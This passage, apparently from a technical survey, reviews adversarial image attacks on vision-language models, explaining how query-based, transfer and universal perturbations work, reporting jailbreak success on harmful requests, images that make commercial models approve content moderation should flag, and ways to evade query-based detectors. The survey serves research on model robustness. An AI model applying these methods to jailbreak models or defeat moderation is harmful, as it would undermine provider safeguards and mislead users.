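| Victim | Clean image | Image-to-text | Image-to-image | Image-to-image, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
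| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Image-to-image matching transferred better to every victim, although image-to-text matching scored much higher on the surrogates. On one version of CLIP, the generated pictures of the target had a similarity of 0.313 to the target text. Photographs perturbed by image-to-image matching reached 0.302, while those perturbed by image-to-text matching reached 0.570. A perturbed photograph that matches the text better than a picture of the target does is probably exploiting a quirk of the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues also suspect overfitting.

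The surrogate stage produced most of the gain on BLIP and UniDiffuser, but queries produced nearly all of it on LLaVA and Img2Prompt. It isn't obvious why eight rough steps helped so much with Img2Prompt. In a separate test on UniDiffuser, splitting the budget of eight levels between the two stages worked better than using all of it on either one.

These figures are similarity scores, and unrelated sentences already score about 0.4. LLaVA's 0.542 is far below the score for repeating the target, although Zhao and colleagues describe the success rate as surprisingly high. The query stage also maximizes CLIP text similarity, the same kind of measure used to judge the result, so some of the improvement may not come from answers that are closer in meaning to the target.

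### When the answer is a sentence

A classifier's score changes a little whenever the image does, but a sentence usually stays the same until the image has changed enough to alter some word, and then it may change a lot. If every noisy copy of an image produces "a dog on a beach", all the differences in the estimate are zero and the attacker learns nothing. This is probably why AttackVLM needs noise with a standard deviation of eight levels, which is as large as the whole perturbation budget. With noise that large, the attacker is estimating how the answer changes across a wide neighbourhood of the image.

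The attacker also depends on a text encoder to measure which of two wrong answers is closer to the target, and the encoder may give a higher score to an answer that shares a word or style with the target than to one that shares its meaning.

Chat models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same image can produce two different sentences, and the attacker may mistake this variation for an effect of the perturbation. Asking four times and averaging halves the random variation but quadruples the number of queries. Some classifiers also give answers that vary at random, and *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to them.

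*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, an attack that creates its perturbation without a surrogate model. HardPatch divides the image into 49 squares and blacks out each in turn to see which ones affect the answer most. It then puts noise in up to four of the most sensitive squares and tries random changes to the noise. For each change, it records only whether the answer's text similarity to the target increased, and it averages the changes that increased it.

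HardPatch raised the similarity between LLaVA-1.5's captions and the target answer "Unknown" from 0.479 to 0.841. The scores on two commercial models, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, were 0.759 and 0.772, below Ai and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 for a successful targeted attack. They report needing 100 to 300 queries, which is hard to reconcile with their settings. Each step tries 200 random changes, so the planned 100 steps on one square would take 20,000 queries.

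### Jailbreak images from probabilities

Two jailbreak attacks measure the probability that the victim assigns to a fixed answer, so they correspond to score-based attacks on classifiers. Unlike the victim's generated text, this probability changes smoothly with the image and doesn't depend on which tokens the model picks.

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, call their version ZO-SPSA, for zeroth-order optimization with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. They use only one random direction per step and keep only the sign of the estimate, so each step draws a random pattern of ups and downs and moves all the pixel values at once, either with the pattern or against it, whichever lowers the loss. They use the loss from Qi and colleagues' white-box attack.

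Because each step is crude, the attack needs many of them. Guan and colleagues give 50,000 as both the number of forward passes and the number of steps, but each step takes two passes, so the attack may have used 100,000 passes. The white-box attack took 5,000 steps. On InstructBLIP, ZO-SPSA ran for an average of 22 hours, compared with 3 for the white-box attack, but it used 29 gigabytes of memory instead of 38 because it doesn't backpropagate.

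They tested InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 with perturbations limited to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and with no limit. On 100 harmful requests not used in the optimization, human judges counted 83% of attempts on InstructBLIP as successful, 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4. The 83% comes from images with no limit on the perturbation, although Guan and colleagues' summary describes the perturbations as imperceptible. The effect at 16/255 was uneven on a second set of requests, judged by GPT-4o. InstructBLIP's rate for violence and crime rose from 12.5% to 75.0%, while LLaVA's rate for threats to humanity rose only from 44.0% to 44.4%.

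Guan and colleagues tested transfer by giving the models sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text and counting how many continuations were toxic. An image computed on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's rate from 34.2% to 64.18% and LLaVA's from 9.2% to 61.52%. These increases are large, but they are the best results from the four budgets, and they measure toxicity, which Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish from a full jailbreak.

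It is also odd that the transferred image did as well as images computed on the victims themselves, which reached 63.95% and 61.40%. Perhaps any heavy noise makes these models' output more toxic, which a comparison with clean images can't rule out. Longer optimization didn't reliably help. In one series of runs, the rate was 54.0% after 10,000 steps, 36.0% after 30,000 and 47.2% after 40,000.

*Zer0-Jack* (Chen, Wang and Wei, 2024) had used the same estimator but changed only one 32 by 32 pixel square of the image at a time. Each square holds about 2% of the pixel values, so the estimate contains much less noise. The attack succeeded on 95% of requests to MiniGPT-4 and 90% to LLaVA-1.5, almost the same as a white-box attack (93% and 91%). On GPT-4o, a jailbreak prompt succeeded 30% of the time alone and 69% with an optimized image.

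### The cost of queries and the risk of detection

*HopSkipJumpAttack* argues that the number of queries a decision-based attack needs directly determines how serious the threat is. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-moderation service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, their median attack would cost about $22 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels only. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that Ilyas and colleagues used about 20,000 queries to make one adversarial image for Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service. Zer0-Jack cost about $0.80 per request on GPT-4o, so price alone does little to deter attackers when the service returns probabilities.

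Good surrogates can greatly reduce the number of queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports fooling Google Cloud Vision on 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries each, using 20 surrogate classifiers and a budget of 12 levels. That attack was untargeted, however. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 transfer attack on GPT-6 Astra used no such queries.

A provider can make query attacks harder by withholding probabilities, as some commercial services already do. Ordinary image files would also hinder ZO-SPSA because they store only whole brightness levels. Its probes change pixel values by far less than one level, so rounding would remove most of the changes and leave the two queries identical.

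The provider can also try to detect the attack from its queries, since few ordinary users send hundreds of copies of one photograph that differ only in faint noise. A detector can store an embedding of each incoming image and raise an alarm when a new one is too close to several earlier ones. Chen and colleagues tested Zer0-Jack against such a detector, using CLIP embeddings. The average distance from each image to its ten nearest neighbours was 739.2, and they report that a detector with an alarm threshold below 50 would hardly affect the attack.

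This is weak evidence that the attack would go unnoticed. Whether 50 is a sensible threshold depends on how far apart ordinary users' images are. The test also seems to have compared images from successive steps of the attack. But a provider would receive both probes from every step, and the two differ only by a small change to one square.

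## Making commercial models describe a different image

A provider can't detect a transfer attack by watching for near-identical queries, because the victim model receives only one finished image. The attacker usually starts with two photographs, a source and a target, and alters the source so that a model they have never queried describes the target. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a picture of a butterfly in this way. Given the result, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all described a person asleep in bed with cats.

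### Matching one photograph to another

The attacker downloads an open encoder, such as CLIP, and perturbs the source image until its embedding is as close as possible to the target image's. AttackVLM used the same image-to-image matching before its queries. The perturbation may also work on the victim model, even though its encoder is different, because, unlike a jailbreak image, it can imitate visual features that many encoders recognize.

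Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that the perturbation must change the output of an unfamiliar encoder, and that the change must then survive the connector and the language model. To compare which parts of an image matter most to different models, they took each model's top 20% of patches, then divided the number two models shared by the number picked by at least one of them. The overlap between a SigLIP encoder and a large CLIP encoder was 0.156. Two random selections would score about 0.04/0.36, or 0.111, so the two encoders agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

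LLaVA-1.5 and the large CLIP encoder scored 0.112, no better than chance, even though LLaVA's own encoder is a CLIP model. A perturbation concentrated on the patches that influence the surrogate may therefore miss the ones that influence the victim's answer. Zhang and colleagues' attack is untargeted, which makes both problems easier to overcome.

### Techniques from attacks on classifiers

The same problem had come up in attacks on classifiers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested many of them under the same conditions. They computed untargeted perturbations on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, and tried them on other classifiers. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier misclassified. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, while Swin and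 ViT are transformers.

| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum and variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 53.5 | 31.9 |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the surrogate and lowered it on the other three. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share, much as a model can overfit its training data. Most later techniques try to prevent this overfitting.

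Momentum, which Dong and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2018, keeps a running total of past gradients:

g ← μ·g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

and each step follows the sign of g. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value runs +3, −2, +3, −2. Ordinary sign steps would raise and lower the value by turns and get nowhere. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 1, 4 and 2, so every step raises it. Variance tuning goes further and in effect uses the average gradient over many images close to the current one. A direction that helps only at one exact point then counts for little.

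Another approach is to attack several surrogates at once, an idea that Nie and colleagues trace to early work including a 2016 paper by Liu, Chen and colleagues, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. In the targeted version for encoders, the attacker maximizes the average match between the altered source x + δ and the target over M surrogates:

maximize (1/M) · Σₘ cos( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target) ).

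A feature that all the encoders recognize raises every term of this sum, while a quirk of one encoder raises only one term. Researchers also computed each gradient on a randomly resized or shifted copy of the image, so that the perturbation couldn't depend on exact pixel positions. Others attacked a classifier's intermediate layers, reasoning that different networks compute similar features before their final outputs.

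Nie and colleagues also reused test conditions from research on classifiers. They used the perturbation budget of 16/255 and the 300 steps that Wang and colleagues describe for targeted attacks, and took their source photographs from a 2017 competition on attacking and defending classifiers.

### From Bard to M-Attack

The 2023 attack on Google's Bard combined a group of surrogates with two other techniques. The first looked for a perturbation around which the surrogates' losses stay low in every direction. Such a perturbation is more likely to still work if the victim's loss has a similar but slightly shifted shape. The second randomly altered the image's frequencies before computing each gradient. Li and colleagues report that the attack had a 22% success rate on Bard, which rejected another 5% of the images.

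When Li and colleagues ran the same attack on newer models in 2025, it made GPT-4o describe the target image in 9% of attempts, Claude 3.5 in 5% and Gemini 2.0 in 4%. They found that when this attack and two others failed, the pixel changes were spread almost evenly over the permitted range and had little recognizable detail. They report that around 20% of the models' answers contained vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract", but their figures for Gemini range from 45% to 76%. So the perturbations affected Gemini without conveying the target image.

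M-Attack mainly changes what the encoders compare. At each step, it crops a random rectangle covering 50% to 100% of the altered source image and enlarges it to full size. It does the same to the target or leaves the target whole. It then takes one gradient-sign step to bring the two embeddings closer, averaging over three CLIP encoders with patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide.

Almost any large rectangle of the finished image must therefore resemble the target, so a pattern is of little use if it works only for one alignment of the pixels with the encoder's patches. The middle of the image lies in nearly every such rectangle, and the perturbation builds up there into recognizable shapes.

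Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 pairs of source and target images. The victim model described both the altered source and the target, and the attack counted as a success if a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

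Cropping the source was essential, but cropping the target hardly mattered. When Li and colleagues matched whole images, they got the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success on the victims, the same overfitting that Wang and colleagues found with ResNet-50. Random rotation also helped, since it moves the content around, but random colour changes did not. Crops covering only 10% to 40% of the image lowered success to 57% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude.

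The choice of surrogates affected each victim differently. Removing the encoder with 32-pixel patches cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, but on GPT-4o only from 95% to 91%. Removing the one with 14-pixel patches cut the rate on GPT-4o to 66% and on Gemini from 78% to 39%. An attacker who doesn't know the characteristics of the victim's encoder therefore has good reason to use varied surrogates.

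### Steadier gradients in M-Attack-V2

In 2026 Zhao and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found that much of M-Attack's computation is wasted. The gradients from two successive steps had a cosine similarity close to zero, even though the steps work on largely the same pixels and would be expected to produce gradients that point in similar directions.

They attribute the inconsistent gradients to the way a vision transformer cuts an image into patches on a fixed grid. Moving the cropped rectangle by a few pixels changes which pixels share a patch, which alters the attention between patches and therefore the whole gradient. ResNet-50, which has no such grid, kept a consistent gradient pattern when the rectangles overlapped heavily. Random cropping therefore produces less consistent gradients on the transformer encoders of vision-language models than on older convolutional classifiers.

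M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from K = 10 rectangles at every step. If one gradient has variance σ² around the useful direction, and the errors of different gradients have an average correlation ρ, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·ρ·σ².

If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging over ten rectangles reduces the variance to a tenth of the original. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between errors, the variance is 0.19σ², and each further rectangle would reduce it by less.

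Cropping the target causes a separate problem because it changes the goal. If the target photograph shows a dog on a beach, a crop may contain only sand. M-Attack-V2 crops the target very lightly and adds two similar photographs from the COCO collection as extra targets with a lower weight. It also uses momentum and a fourth CLIP encoder. With all these changes, the similarity between successive gradients rises to about 0.2.

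Zhao and colleagues tested more recent victims than Li and colleagues had, again with 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.3.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two non-CLIP surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 99 |

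The two extra surrogates are InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They helped most on the three GPT models, so the CLIP surrogates alone were probably too similar to one another for attacking those models.

Some of these figures are unstable. In a separate comparison of budgets, Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 succeeds on 58% of pairs with GPT-6 Luna and 68% with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 76% and 60% in the table. With 100 pairs, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about five points, so the gap on Luna is larger than one would expect from chance alone. In their more reliable test with 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% of pairs with Astra, 52% with Sol, 61% with Luna, 97% with Grok and 88% with Gemini. M-Attack succeeded on between 26% and 32% with the GPT models.

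The success rate also depends on the budget. With the GPT-6 models, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs at 8/255 and 13% to 20% at 4/255. Zhao and colleagues also showed a mixture of altered and unaltered images to people who knew that some had been altered, and asked them which were which. The participants identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. In the 16/255 test, they correctly judged 98% of the unaltered images to be unaltered. Changes at 16/255 are therefore hard to notice in many photographs, but they are far from invisible.

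### How O-Attack works

O-Attack, published by Nie and colleagues in September 2026, starts from an observation about which of CLIP's layers contain information about captions. CLIP's training compares images with texts only at the last layer, and earlier attacks also matched images there. Nie and colleagues tested whether the layers just before it would work as well.

They compared layers with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Given 1,000 photographs, for example, a layer produces a vector for each one. These vectors are centered by subtracting their mean, and the similarities between every pair of them form a table. CKA is the cosine similarity between two layers' tables. It can compare layers whose vectors have different numbers of entries, and rotating one layer's vectors doesn't change the result. A high value means that photographs with similar vectors in one layer tend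 to have similar vectors in the other.

Several late layers of CLIP's image network aligned with late layers of its text network at least as well as the final pair did. Some late layers of the surrogate also resembled the encoder of one victim model, InternVL3.5, more closely than the last layer did. O-Attack therefore matches the images at many late layers at once, using the last 15 layers of the largest CLIP encoder and the last four of each of the two smaller ones. Earlier attacks on classifiers also used intermediate layers, but O-Attack leaves out the early layers, where images and captions don't yet correspond.

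O-Attack then varies the surrogates with dropout, a technique normally used in training that switches off a random share of a network's internal values. It applies dropout while computing the perturbation, so each step uses slightly different versions of the three encoders. In effect, this gives the attacker a large group of surrogates without downloading more models. The maximum share switched off rises during the run, from 10% to 15% for the big encoder and from 5% to 10% for the others.

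Finally, the attack rewards agreement. At each step it scores the altered source on ten random crops with every encoder. One score measures how close the source is to the target photograph. Another measures how much closer it is to captions of the target than to captions of the original. For each score, the attack raises the average μ and penalizes the variance σ²:

minimize −μ + λσ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

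Suppose a perturbation scores 0.9 on one surrogate and 0.3 on another, while a different perturbation scores 0.7 and 0.5. Both average 0.6. If the victim happens to behave like whichever surrogate is less favourable, the first perturbation scores only 0.3 on it and the second scores 0.5. Nie and colleagues prove a general version. If the victim acts like some reweighted mixture of the surrogate conditions, its average score is at least

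μ − √κ · σ,

where κ measures how far the new weights depart from equal ones. A victim identical to one of two surrogates has κ = 1. With standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives the same 0.3 and 0.5.

The proof explains why the penalty might help, but nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 behaves like any mixture of CLIP encoders. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a high CKA doesn't establish this. They also measured CKA on ordinary photographs, and two encoders that represent those similarly may still differ on an image that an optimizer has altered.

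### Results on ten commercial models

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on 1,000 pairs at 16/255, using the same three CLIP surrogates as M-Attack. They raised the threshold for success to 0.5.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
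| Qwen3.5 | 40.9 | 77.9 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9 | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
| Average | 36.2 | 65.5 | 77.1 |

Nie and colleagues call all ten victims frontier commercial models, but elsewhere they describe four of them (Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5) as open-weight. The Gemini and Step models are also small, fast versions. On a second group of 14 widely used models, O-Attack's success rate averaged 81.7%. The hardest victim in either group was Seed 2.0 Lite, on which O-Attack succeeded for 49.2% of pairs. No other attack tested exceeded 23.4% on that model, and Nie and colleagues don't explain why it was so resistant.

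O-Attack's advantage over M-Attack-V2 is large on GPT-5.4 and slight on GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5. O-Attack used three surrogates and M-Attack-V2 used four, so extra surrogates don't explain the advantage. With one surrogate, O-Attack averaged 60.0% on six of the victim models, compared with 81.4% for the full version.

Removing parts of the method suggests where the improvement comes from. Without the captions, the average on the six victims fell to 64.2%, and without dropout to 71.2%. A version that kept only the reward for agreement reached 59.8%, far above M-Attack's 39.7%. That version probably also benefited from averaging over many crops, as M-Attack-V2 does, so one can't credit the variance penalty with the whole difference. Cutting the number of crops from ten to three lowered the full attack to 71.7% and reduced the computing time per image on a single consumer graphics card from about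 245 seconds to 86.

O-Attack computes a perturbation without querying the victim model. However, Nie and colleagues compared dropout settings on the same six commercial models as in their main results, and the main results use the settings that scored best. The other settings averaged between 72.7% and 75.8%. An attacker who couldn't test settings on the victim models might therefore do somewhat worse than the main results.

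The attack succeeded much less often with a smaller perturbation budget. Its success rate across the six victim models averaged 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255, where it ranged from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen3.5. The rates for individual models at these budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests that Nie and colleagues used far fewer pairs, perhaps 100. At 8/255, where the changes were hard to see, the newer attack succeeded about four times as often as M-Attack, which averaged 12.2%.

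The altered images also made the models worse at answering specific questions. On 300 photographs with questions from VQA v2, the six models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. This test was untargeted, so the attack could succeed more easily because any wrong answer counted. In a moderation test, similar perturbations made commercial models approve images they should have flagged. Asking a model to reason for longer did not reliably protect it.

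### What a similarity score counts as success

All these percentages depend on a language model's similarity score for two short descriptions. Li and colleagues and Nie and colleagues gave the model nearly the same scoring instructions. A score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that the descriptions share a general theme but are not highly similar, and a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means that they have the same subject but with a different perspective or missing details. Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 therefore accepts many answers that Nie and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 rejects.

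Li and colleagues show how much this matters by scoring 1,000 pairs on GPT-4o and counting how often M-Attack and an earlier method, AnyAttack, each succeeded at several thresholds.

| Threshold | M-Attack | AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

The images and answers are the same in every row, yet M-Attack looks twice as good as AnyAttack at 0.3 and more than seven times as good at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack leads 21.1% to 19.4% at 0.3 but trails 4.6% to 5.5% at 0.5. The judge seems to use only a few different scores, since the rates at 0.4 were identical to those at 0.5. On GPT-4o, the whole drop from 86.8% to 61.4% therefore happened between 0.3 and 0.4.

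The attacks usually convey the main subject of the target photograph but often lose other details, so they succeed less often on a stricter check that uses keywords. People listed the main things in each target, such as "kid, eating, cake", and a language model looked for them in the victim's description. On the original 100 pairs, where M-Attack had a success rate of 95% on GPT-4o, only 13% of the descriptions contained every keyword and 54% contained at least half. M-Attack-V2 got every keyword into 20% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions and 48% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's.

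Nie and colleagues' examples include many such mixtures. In one, the source image showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. GPT-5.4 described sheep peeking out of a trailer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described sheep in a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top, and Seed 2.0 Lite called the picture a surreal edit. A judge looking for a shared main subject could count all three as successes, although the last answer would give a user some warning that the image was doctored.

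Judges rarely give a high score by accident, because failed attacks get rates close to zero. Even at the lenient threshold, AttackVLM's surrogate stage alone scored between 0% and 5% on Zhao and colleagues' six commercial victim models. A rate of 50% or more therefore can't be due to chance resemblance between descriptions.

### Two attacks that scored about 2% or less

AnyAttack averaged a 2.1% success rate on the ten commercial models Nie and colleagues tested, and Chain of Attack, another 2025 method, averaged 0.6%. AnyAttack's low rate is surprising, given that it reached 41.9% on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test. Zhao and colleagues also found it fairly effective on much newer models, with success rates between 22% and 39% on 1,000 pairs.

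The threshold accounts for part of the difference, since AnyAttack produces many scores just above 0.3 and few above 0.5. But it can't account for all of it, because AnyAttack's average similarity score, which doesn't depend on any threshold, was only 0.062 in Nie and colleagues' tests. If a share p of the scores lie above 0.3, the average must be more than 0.3·p, so at most 0.062/0.3, or about 21%, of AnyAttack's scores can have been above 0.3. The same calculation gives a limit of 18% on Grok 4.3, while Zhao and colleagues measured 39% on Grok 4.7.

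Something besides the threshold must therefore have differed. The attacked models were different versions, and the judges may have differed in strictness. The target photographs also came from different collections. AnyAttack trains a network to generate the noise for any target instead of optimizing each image separately, and such a network may do worse on targets unlike its training images. None of the published comparisons isolates these causes.

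Chain of Attack's failure is easier to explain. It used a single surrogate, the CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, and matched images only at its last layer. It also failed on open models, scoring 0.6% on LLaVA-1.6. AttackVLM's surrogate stage, which is similar in its number of surrogates and choice of layer, also scored close to zero. However, an attack can succeed with a single surrogate, as O-Attack did with an average of 60.0%. Using many crops and late layers seems to matter at least as much as the number of encoders.

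### Newer models

The thresholds, judges and pairs all differ between O-Attack's 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and M-Attack-V2's 60% on GPT-6 Astra, so these results don't show which method is better or which model is safer. The fair comparison between the two methods is Nie and colleagues' own, which used the same victim models for both. Zhao and colleagues didn't test O-Attack, so its success on the GPT-6 models is unknown.

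Newer models are evidently not always harder to fool. M-Attack's success rates can be roughly compared across the two laboratory reports because both used 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.3. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and 98% on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. On Claude models, its success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge also changed, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, but a stricter or more lenient judge should have moved the rates for both families in the same direction.

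Neither Nie and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Results on earlier models are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on these, since M-Attack's success rate changed by more than 50 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

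## One perturbation for many prompts and images

Most of the attacks above need a new computation for every photograph. A universal perturbation works on almost any photograph, so an attacker can compute it once and add it to each new one. Researchers found such perturbations for image classifiers in 2016.

### Universal perturbations in classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one small pattern can make a classifier mislabel most natural photographs. The pattern δ has to satisfy

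f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for most images x, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x.

Their algorithm builds the pattern from many small corrections, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains. It adds the current pattern to a training image, finds the smallest further change that makes the model label that image differently, and adds this change to the pattern. If the pattern now exceeds the size budget, the algorithm shrinks it to fit before moving to the next image. It goes through the training images several times, until the pattern fools a large share of them.

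According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns limited to 4% of the image's magnitude fooled leading classifiers on about 80% of images or more. Around 2,000 training images were enough to make a pattern that fooled a classifier at least half of the time. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives 10/255, about 4% of the pixel range, as a popular limit for this kind of attack.

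An attacker can also look for a universal perturbation with PGD, by replacing the loss for one image with the average over N images:

maximize (1/N) · Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with no entry of δ larger than ε in absolute value.

In the linear model from the first section, a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ for every image. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so a universal perturbation can work only if many images are vulnerable in similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that they are, because the boundaries between labels have related shapes near different images. Their perturbations also fooled networks other than the one each was computed for.

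### Holding across prompts

A classifier always answers the same question, but the user of an LVLM can ask anything about a picture. An attacker who wants one particular answer whatever the user asks has to average over K prompts as well as N images:

minimize (1/NK) · Σᵢ Σⱼ L(xᵢ + δ, qⱼ, a_target),

where L(x, q, a) is the loss of answer a for image x and prompt q.

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, studied attacks on a single image that work across many prompts. They tried to alter a photograph so that OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP would answer "unknown" to every prompt about it. Such an attack could mislead a model's users, or stop a model from extracting private information from personal photographs. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and an attempt counted as a success only if the output matched the target exactly.

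Averaging over more prompts helped at first, but the gains soon stopped. Luo and colleagues therefore added an opponent to the optimization. Their Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA) solves

min over δ, max over r: L(x + δ, q + r, a_target),

where q now stands for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and r is a learned change to them. At each step, the attack picks a training prompt at random, moves the pixels in the direction that makes "unknown" more likely, and clips the image to the budget. Every few steps, it also moves that prompt's embeddings in the direction that makes "unknown" less likely. The image has to overcome prompts that increasingly resist it. The attacker then discards r, and the finished image meets only ordinary prompts.

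Suppose one perturbation has a loss of 0.1 on the training prompts but 3.0 once their embeddings shift slightly, while another has a loss of 0.3 on the training prompts and 0.6 after the shift. Plain averaging selects the first, while the min–max version selects the second, which is more likely to work when a user words the question differently.

The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model answered "unknown", averaged over four groups of prompts: general questions, questions about the particular photograph, requests for a label and requests for a caption.

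| Training prompts | OpenFlamingo, averaging | OpenFlamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, averaging | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 44 | 34 | 60 |
| 5 | 56 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| 10 | 62 | 74 | 71 | 86 |
| 50 | 57 | 75 | 70 | 90 |
| 100 | 60 | 77 | 69 | 92 |

CroPA with five prompts did better than averaging over a hundred. It was also faster, passing 60% after about 500 steps, while averaging over ten prompts needed more than 1,000. At a budget of 8/255, however, its lead on OpenFlamingo with ten prompts was half as large (45% against 39%).

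Luo and colleagues attribute the advantage to the changed embeddings lying between those of real words. Written prompts can't reach that space, so adding more of them can't replace the changed embeddings. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot in which the changed prompts hardly overlap with the originals. But such plots distort distances, and each changed token was still closer to its original word than to any other. The changes were therefore probably small, and may have helped mainly because they were chosen to weaken the attack.

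The success rate also depended on the kind of prompt and the target. With a hundred prompts, OpenFlamingo answered "unknown" to 99% of the questions specific to the photograph but only 44% of the requests for a caption. With ten prompts, the target "metaphor" succeeded 87% of the time and "not sure" only 55%, although "not sure" is a more natural answer to a question about a picture.

A CroPA perturbation works across many prompts, but its success rate fell to nearly zero when Luo and colleagues also varied the image. Perturbations computed on BLIP-2 worked on InstructBLIP 8% of the time, and those computed on InstructBLIP worked on BLIP-2 6% of the time. Luo and colleagues suggested computing the perturbation over many images, as the attacks on classifiers do, but left this to later work.

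### Models that take several images

Some LVLMs take several images at once, such as all the pictures on a web page. An attacker who places an advertisement there controls one or two of the pictures and doesn't know what the others show or their order in the model's input. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, designed a pair of universal perturbations for this situation. They optimized the pair on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, with 17,000 training examples and a budget of 12/255, then tested it unchanged on six other models. According to the longer version of *LAMP* (2026), the optimization took about 48 hours of GPU time, and applying the result to a new example takes half a second.

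The loss lowers the probability of the correct answer and pushes the model's internal vectors and attention weights away from their normal values. Ishmam and colleagues also added a "contagious" term,

L_contagious = −(attention from clean tokens to perturbed-image tokens),

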